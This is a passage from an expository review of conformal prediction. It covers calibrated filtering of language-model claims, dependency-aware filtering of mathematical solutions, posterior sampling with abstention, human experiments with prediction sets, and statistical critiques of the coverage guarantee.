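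Standard training methods rely on calculating how a small change in the weights affects the number of claims kept. This number jumps whenever a claim crosses the threshold, so a smooth curve replaces the jump. The threshold also changes with the weights, but it is determined by a few calibration examples whose scores lie exactly on the fitted threshold function, so its rate of change can be computed from those examples alone.

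At 90 percent confidence on the medical questions, the learned score kept 39 percent of the claims on average, compared with 24 percent for the frequency score. The guarantee still held because the final calibration used separate data. But learning a score can make coverage less even. In a simulation, a score trained only for the marginal guarantee gave shorter intervals but very poor coverage for the noisiest inputs. Training with the feature-dependent threshold avoided this.

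### Thresholds from the wording of the question

The method of Cherian and colleagues requires the user to name groups or features. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, instead use the wording of the prompt. They convert each prompt into a list of 32 numbers that represents its meaning, and train a small network to predict the prompt's threshold from these numbers. They then divide each prompt's scores by its predicted threshold and calibrate as usual on other data. Errors in the predictions can make coverage less even across prompts, but they do not affect the overall guarantee.

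The tests used texts about eight kinds of subject, with 300 prompts for each. The table gives the share of texts without false claims for Mistral 7B, a small open model. The target was 80 percent.

| Subject | One threshold | Threshold from the prompt | Method of Cherian and colleagues | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 82.4% | 80.1% |
| Artworks | 75.5% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
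| Landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 82.3% | 80.1% |
| Average distance from 80%, all eight subjects | 3.6 points | 0.9 points | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |

Only the last two methods require knowing the kind of subject. With Google's Gemma 3, the single threshold did worse, reaching only 65 percent for artworks, and the threshold from the prompt raised this to 81 percent.

Coverage was even, but the filtered texts were not useful. For each kind of subject, the filter removed between 80 and 92 percent of the claims, including about 82 percent of the correct ones. With either of the first two methods, the average text kept fewer than five claims. The scores came from the probabilities the small models gave to their own words, and even the best score was a weak guide to which claims were false.

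### Claims that depend on each other

Most claims in a biography are true or false on their own, but a step in a mathematical solution usually relies on earlier ones, and deleting one can leave the rest meaningless or misleading. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's problems is to find the sum of all integers that satisfy both |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. The correct integers are −8 and −7, which sum to −15. GPT-4 wrongly concluded that the integers are −7 and 7 and gave their sum as 0. The filter removed the claim that these are the integers but kept the statement that −7 and 7 add up to 0. The filtered text has no false claim, but a reader would take 0 to be the answer.

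*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) requires each remaining claim to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. For example, *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) uses the proof that √2 is irrational, in which the claim that p² is even is justified only if the text still contains p² = 2q². What counts as background knowledge depends on the question, since a proof that √2 is irrational cannot assume that fact.

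Their method has four steps.

1. A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, lists which earlier claims each claim relies on. The result is a *dependency graph*.
2. For each possible threshold, delete the claims whose scores are too low, and then every claim that relies on a deleted one, directly or through other claims.
3. For each calibration solution, find how far the threshold can be relaxed before the remaining text contains an error or an unsupported step.
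4. Choose the threshold for new solutions from these values by the conformal rule.

On competition problems, 90 percent of the solutions this method produced were correct and properly supported, and it kept close to 80 percent of the claims. Filtering the claims independently fell short of the target when solutions also had to be properly supported. A simpler remedy is to filter the claims independently and then delete those that have lost their support. This is also safe, but it deletes more than necessary because the calibration does not account for the second deletion.

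The partial solutions were also a better starting point for another attempt. GPT-4's original answers were wrong 28 percent of the time. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues filtered the solutions with a 95 percent target and asked the model to fill in the gaps, 10 percent of the new answers were wrong with the dependency graph and 26 percent with independent filtering. With a 90 percent target, the error rates were 11 and 17 percent.

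The method needs a usable graph of how claims depend on each other. GPT-4o had difficulty producing one for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical, some with claims that relied on each other in a circle. If annotators judge each remaining text as a whole, a bad graph makes the filter delete too much or too little but does not break the guarantee. Judging single claims and relying on the graph for the rest takes less work, but an unsupported step can then go unnoticed if the graph is missing a link.

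### Sampling whole answers instead of editing them

A filter can only shorten an answer, even when the model could have written a better one. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, instead choose among whole answers. A second model rates the probability that each claim is correct, assuming that the earlier ones are, and the product of these ratings is the answer's score. Ten claims rated 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. The system then draws a random answer from the model's distribution, restricted to answers that score above a threshold, which is why the method is called *posterior sampling*.

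The threshold needs calibration because the ratings are not accurate probabilities. If they were, a threshold of 0.9 would be enough for 90 percent reliability. The model may also have no high-scoring answer, so Emmenegger and colleagues add an abstention such as "I don't know who that is", which always passes. They give it a weight of 10 percent before the restriction.

For calibration, they draw 20 answers to each question and label them. Suppose 10 of the 20 pass a certain threshold and 2 of those contain a false claim. The probability of returning a false answer is then

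(0.9 × 2/20) / (0.1 + 0.9 × 10/20) = 0.09/0.55, or 16 percent,

and the probability of abstaining is 0.1/0.55, or 18 percent. If only one answer passes, the system abstains 69 percent of the time, and if none passes, it always abstains. The user wants the lowest threshold at which the average probability of a false answer is small enough. Conformal risk control supplies the rule, with the adjustment described earlier for losses that can rise as well as fall, because a stricter threshold sometimes removes correct answers and leaves false ones.

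They compared this with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, using Llama 3.3 70B for 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Both methods met their targets. For mathematics, the filter very often produced incomplete solutions once the target reached 60 percent. Posterior sampling lost fewer complete solutions than the filter as the target rose. When it did not abstain, the share of its solutions that reached the correct final answer increased.

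When the system gave a biography instead of abstaining, the text was longer than a filtered one, and GPT-5.4, as judge, rated it more complete and more helpful. But when abstentions were included in the average, the filtered biographies scored higher, because GPT-5.4 rated even a heavily cut biography above none at all. No people rated the texts, so the comparison does not show which approach readers would prefer.

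Abstentions count as correct, so the answers the system does give can be less reliable than the target, as with SCP-NL2TL. Emmenegger and colleagues found that their biographies were slightly less likely to be error-free than the filter's non-empty ones. The exact guarantee also applies only when the system chooses among a fixed number of samples, 20 in their case. If it keeps sampling until an answer passes, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of calibration samples per question grows.

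### Whose facts, and which people

All these guarantees apply only to prompts like those used for calibration. Cherian and colleagues' method extends them to changes in the mix of prompts, such as a larger share of obscure people, but only if the user has planned for those changes. People without a Wikipedia page are harder to cover, because Cherian's and Emmenegger's groups both used Wikipedia to label the claims and so could not include such people in the calibration data, even though a model probably knows least about them.

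The guarantees also depend on the annotator who decides which calibration claims are false. As with the judges of sampled answers, the danger is that the annotator accepts false claims rather than rejecting true ones. Small error rates add up here, because a single false claim makes the whole text count as wrong. If 2 percent of the claims the annotator accepts are false, independently of one another, and a filtered biography keeps ten claims, a stated reliability of 80 percent is really about 65 percent.

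Most of the larger experiments used language models as annotators. For the medical questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo checked each claim against a reference answer, and other language models had written many of the reference answers. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgements on 40 claims. They agreed well, with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 would be perfect), and GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly rejections of true claims, which is safer than accepting false ones. But 40 claims are too few to rule out that it accepts false claims a few percent of the time.

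## Image-labelling experiments: what people do with prediction sets

A prediction set can have the guaranteed coverage and still not help the person using it. Most users must choose a single answer, as a doctor does when deciding which disease to treat. Only experiments with people can show whether the set helps them choose correctly more often, and researchers ran few such experiments before 2024.

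### Conformal sets against lists of three

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 paid participants and a preregistered main analysis. The trial used three tasks: choosing among 20 names for an everyday object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, deciding which of ten emotions a Reddit comment expressed, and deciding which of ten types a name in a Wikipedia sentence belonged to.

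Each person did one task under one of three conditions, which made nine groups of 50. They had no help, saw the model's three most probable labels, or saw a conformal set built with the penalised score. Cresswell and colleagues matched the coverage of the two displays, at between 92 and 98 percent depending on the task, and told participants the figure. Neither display showed the model's probabilities or its ranking of the labels.

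The table gives the differences in accuracy between groups, measured in standard deviations of the participants' scores.

| Task | Labels per conformal set | Lists of three against no help | Conformal sets against no help | Conformal sets against lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

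On the emotions task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1 percent of the time and people with lists of three were right 55.4 percent of the time, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

People did best when the set contained a single label. In a follow-up on the emotions task, a less well-tuned version of the method gave sets averaging 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell to 56.9 percent. Conformal sets are shorter than lists of three, and their size also indicates how sure the model is, but the trial cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

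Even with this help, people did worse than the model alone on two of the three tasks. The model's top label was right for 67 percent of the Reddit comments, eight percentage points more than people got right with conformal sets. On the objects task, people with help beat the model overall, but not for every object. The model was poor at recognising bandages and batteries, and its sets tended to make people less accurate on these objects than they were unaided. The separate group thresholds described earlier enlarge the sets for groups that the model predicts badly, so if people do worse with larger sets, equal coverage need not bring equal accuracy.

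### A thousand labels and damaged photographs

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, gave 600 participants a harder task. Each labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, choosing among all 1,000 classes with a search tool. A quarter of the participants saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a 95 percent conformal set. The top-one and top-ten displays included softmax scores, but the conformal sets did not.

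Zhang and colleagues added heavy blur, snow or frost to 12 of each person's 16 photographs, which made those photographs unlike the calibration data. They also chose equal numbers of easy and hard photographs, and equal numbers with smaller and larger prediction sets. The table gives accuracy for four kinds of photograph.

| Photographs | Labels per conformal set | Top label | Top ten labels | Conformal set |
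|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Damaged, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Damaged, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Damaged, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The model's top label was always right for the easy damaged photographs, so further labels only gave people more wrong answers to choose from, but it was almost never right for the hard ones. The ten-label lists contained the true label for 60 percent of the photographs with smaller conformal sets and 20 percent of those with larger ones, while the conformal sets contained it for 90 percent of both groups. Conformal sets helped with the hard photographs because they grew to include more labels, but people still found the right label only about half the time. With about 91 labels per set, they did no better than people without predictions,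 who were right 52.2 percent of the time.

Over all 16 photographs, people were right 41 percent of the time without help, 63 percent with the top label, 64 percent with ten labels and 66 percent with conformal sets. The conformal sets' small lead depends on the mix of photographs, which the researchers chose. It also depends on the sets' coverage, which was not guaranteed because the damaged photographs were not exchangeable with the calibration data. Coverage stayed near 80 percent in the other selections of damaged photographs the researchers tried, but the experiments with CLIP on sketches show that it can collapse for some classes.

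The two trials differ in ways that probably explain their results. Cresswell and colleagues hid the model's probabilities, so participants could judge its confidence only from the size of the set. Zhang and colleagues showed softmax probabilities in the displays they compared with prediction sets. Set size probably matters too, because a person can quickly weigh two or three labels but not 30.

### Taking away the freedom to overrule

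A system can also require people to choose a label from the prediction set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared a strict system of this kind with a lenient one that also offered "Other". They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. Working alone, people were right 76 percent of the time and the classifier 84.8 percent. The strict system gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every miscoverage level worth considering.

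This is surprising, because under the strict system a person is always wrong when the set lacks the true label. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) offers an explanation from the same data. Under the lenient system, people more often gave a wrong answer when the set contained the true label than found the true label when the set lacked it. Some of those wrong answers were presumably other labels in the set, which the strict system would also have allowed, so the direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence.

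The strict system also changes how to choose the miscoverage level. Suppose that at 98 percent coverage, people pick the right label from 85 percent of the sets that contain it, and that at 92 percent coverage, where the sets are smaller, they pick it from 94 percent. Their accuracy then rises from 83 percent to 86 percent with the smaller sets. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore search for the threshold that gives people the highest accuracy.

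With their 120 calibration photographs there are 120 possible thresholds, and testing each on people would be slow. They assume that someone who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. One answer then settles the outcome for many thresholds:

1. Show a person the set given by the middle threshold.
2. If she is right, she would also have been right with every smaller set that contains the true label, and wrong with every set that lacks it.
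3. If she is wrong although the set contained the true label, she would also have been wrong with every larger set.
4. If the set lacked the true label, she would have been wrong with every smaller set.

Each answer determines the result for at least about half of the remaining thresholds, so about seven answers are enough for all 120. Nobody can check the assumption for a single person, because that person cannot answer the same question afresh with a different set. On average, though, people did better with smaller sets unless the photographs were very easy.

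The participants had no information that the classifier lacked, whereas a doctor who has spoken to the patient does and might have good reason to overrule a set. Requiring people to choose from the set can also harm someone who would have been right alone, and *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) aims to limit how often that happens. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use the sets to decide which of several people's labels to count for each image. Their gains come from a simulation on labels that people had already given without seeing the sets.

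### Recht's objections

In 2024, before publishing the blind rule described earlier, Benjamin Recht argued in blog posts that the conformal guarantee matters little for decisions. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University and a co-author of Zhang's experiment, summarises and answers his argument in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*

Recht mainly argues that average coverage gives little information about an individual case. Suppose a 90 percent method returns both possible diagnoses for half of the patients. Those sets are always right, so the sets with one diagnosis are right only 80 percent of the time. A doctor who sees a single diagnosis and assumes it has a 90 percent chance of being right is overconfident, and single-diagnosis sets are the ones people find most useful. The example counts against a common reading that 90 percent applies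 to each set, and against showing that figure beside every set. The guarantee is still true as an average over patients. The impossibility theorem shows that a method that works for every distribution cannot also promise 90 percent for each patient.

John Cherian's reply, *On conformal prediction*, accepts part of this. Random variation between calibration sets usually affects coverage more than the finite-sample correction does, so Cherian concludes that the exact guarantee matters most for extreme confidence levels and small calibration sets. He sees the real contribution as the score and the measurement of errors on held-out data. A better score adapts the sets to the input, and his work with Gibbs and Candès on the crime data guarantees coverage for groups that the user specifies. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (Duchi, 2025) gives new proofs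 that split conformal prediction comes near its target coverage with high probability for the calibration set the user actually has.

Recht also complains that conformal validity "almost invites you to use garbage prediction functions". Such functions produce large sets, so this is an objection to reporting coverage without set size. Tibshirani and colleagues see the method as an addition to a model the user already believes is good.

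His objection about actions is harder to answer. If a doctor gives antibiotics because "sepsis" is in the set, she changes what happens to the patient, but the calibration data came from patients whose doctors hadn't seen any sets. Exchangeability then fails, so the guarantee no longer holds. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) deals with coverage when the outcome depends on the action.

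Recht argues that when people can correct their mistakes, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct", and a single prediction followed by corrections is nearly as good. That may be true of many small, repeated decisions. A reader of Hullman's post objects that a wrong diagnosis often leaves only worse options later. Hullman adds that a prediction set may remind a hurried doctor of a disease she had not considered.

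Hullman (2024) shares most of Recht's doubts but not his conclusion. In *conformal prediction and people*, she argues that every measure of uncertainty is incomplete, so researchers should compare how people use prediction sets with how they use the alternatives. She also warns against overconfidence. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) lists misconceptions about the method, including the belief that the nonconformity score protects against distribution shift.

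### Adding costs

Every miss lowers coverage equally, but decisions depend on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a doctor examines a mole and rates the harm of each possible result from 0 (none) to 100.

| Action | If the mole is harmless | If it is melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Send the patient home | 0 | 100 |
| Take a biopsy | 10 | 20 |
| Operate at once | 50 | 5 |

If the prediction set contains both diagnoses, the greatest possible harm is 100 for sending the patient home, 20 for a biopsy and 50 for an operation, so a cautious doctor orders the biopsy. Kiyani and colleagues (2025) justify this *max-min rule*, which picks the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. They show that prediction sets are the right way to express uncertainty for someone who wants the best result she can count on with a chosen probability. In at least 90 percent of cases, the harm is no greater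 than the worst result for the chosen action within the set.

The rule ignores the up to 10 percent of cases in which the set misses the true answer, so it sends the patient home if the set contains only "harmless". *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) also weighs the harm from answers outside the set. If the 90 percent held for this patient, the expected harm could be as high as 0.1 × 100 = 10 for sending the patient home and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 for a biopsy, so sending the patient home is slightly better. If the same set had only 85 percent coverage, the figures would be 15 and 11.5, and the biopsy would be better.

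A trustworthy probability would be more useful than the set. If the doctor knew that the chance of melanoma was 5 percent, sending the patient home would have an expected harm of 5, compared with 10.5 for a biopsy. But a set with both diagnoses would lead her to the biopsy whether the chance was 5 percent or 50. The central point of *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman et al., 2025) is that the best way to use calibrated probabilities is known, whereas the best use of a conformal set is not defined. The doctor might pick the most familiar label in the set, treat all the labels as equally likely, or take the set's size as a sign to order more tests.

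This is evidence against giving people only a prediction set and expecting good decisions, but not against prediction sets in general. If the doctor has no trustworthy probability, she can still choose an action by applying the max-min rule to the set. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues that conformal methods have had limited practical impact because predictions are almost never the end goal, and recommends controlling how errors affect the decision.

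### A set is not a probability distribution

Bayesian statisticians object that a prediction set can't be updated with new evidence. Suppose a patient has a 70 percent chance of flu, a 20 percent chance of pneumonia and a 10 percent chance of something else. A new test is positive for 90 percent of pneumonia patients and 10 percent of the others, and this patient tests positive. Bayes' rule raises the probability of pneumonia to 69 percent. A doctor who had only the set {flu, pneumonia} would have no probabilities to update, and would need a new calibration set of patients who had taken the test.

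Combining sets also weakens the coverage guarantee. If one 90 percent set comes from a scan and another from a blood test, the diagnoses that appear in both are only guaranteed to include the true one at least 80 percent of the time, because the two sets may miss it for different patients.

Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) prove formal versions of such complaints in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*. The split method can give the same patient different sets at two hospitals that differ only in their mix of patients, because each hospital's threshold depends on its mix. Under a correct probability model, the mix would not matter. They also show that someone who treats successive conformal predictions as beliefs, and accepts bets on them, can face a collection of bets that each look favourable but together are certain to lose. Conformal and Bayesian prediction agree only in exceptional cases.

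None of this contradicts the coverage guarantee, as Datta and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend using a probability model to carry uncertainty from step to step, then applying conformal prediction once at the end as a guardrail. The two can be combined easily because a Bayesian model's predictive density can serve as the nonconformity score, as Hullman notes in *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*. The guardrail is useful because a Bayesian model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, as in Gammerman and Vovk's experiment with a false assumption about the weights.

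Some conformal sets are also what a Bayesian would choose. Suppose each label in a set adds a loss of λ, and leaving out the true label adds a loss of 1. Including a label with probability p changes the expected loss by λ − p, so the best set contains every label with a probability above λ. The simple score gives the same rule. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) uses a relationship of this kind to bound how much the sets shrink when the model's inputs become more informative.

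Here calibration, rather than the user, sets the penalty for an extra label. A threshold of 0.83 makes λ equal to 0.17, so an extra label counts about a sixth as much as a miss. Both penalties are the same for every label, so missing a brain haemorrhage counts no more than missing a migraine. A user who weighs these errors differently needs a different score.

### The cost of pooling the errors

A *conformal predictive system* combines intervals at every confidence level into a full distribution. For the usual score, the distance from the prediction, it takes the model's errors on the calibration examples and places the same spread around every new prediction. Cotton (2026), in *Marginally Useful*, calculates how much this worsens the *log-score*, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

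Suppose a model's crime predictions are always off by 1 in half of all towns and by 3 in the other half, and are equally likely to be too high or too low. Pooling the errors gives −3, −1, 1 and 3 a probability of one quarter each in every town. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of town apart gives one half to each of the two errors possible in a given town. She always gives the actual error twice the probability, so her log-score is better by one bit (log₂ 2). More calibration data would not narrow the gap, because the pooled probabilities are already exact.

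A betting example illustrates the loss. A bookmaker who trusts the pooled forecast would pay £4 on a winning £1 bet on any of the four errors. In a town of the first kind, an informed gambler puts half of her money on −1 and half on 1. One bet must win and pay four times its stake, so she doubles her money in every town.

Cotton proves that the gap always equals the *mutual information* between the error and the input, which measures how much the input reveals about the error. Predicting the average outcome perfectly would not remove the gap, because some towns would still be harder to predict than others.

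Cotton attributes this loss to the split conformal guarantee, but in the proof it comes from using one error distribution for every input. Dividing each error by an estimate of the local noise keeps the guarantee and can recover much of the loss. Cotton accepts that the result does not apply to that score, to conformalized quantile regression or to separate thresholds for groups. Cotton considers conformal prediction often ideal for choosing a shortlist or deciding which cases to pass to a person.

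Cotton mainly objects to how people advertise conformal prediction. One popular forecasting library gives it a check mark for its calibration guarantee, and gives standard statistical methods only a tilde. But two forecasters who predict the same average and use the distance score get identical intervals, even if one claims a spread of errors a hundred times wider than the other. Their coverage is therefore identical too, so a user who needs the whole distribution should also compare log-scores.
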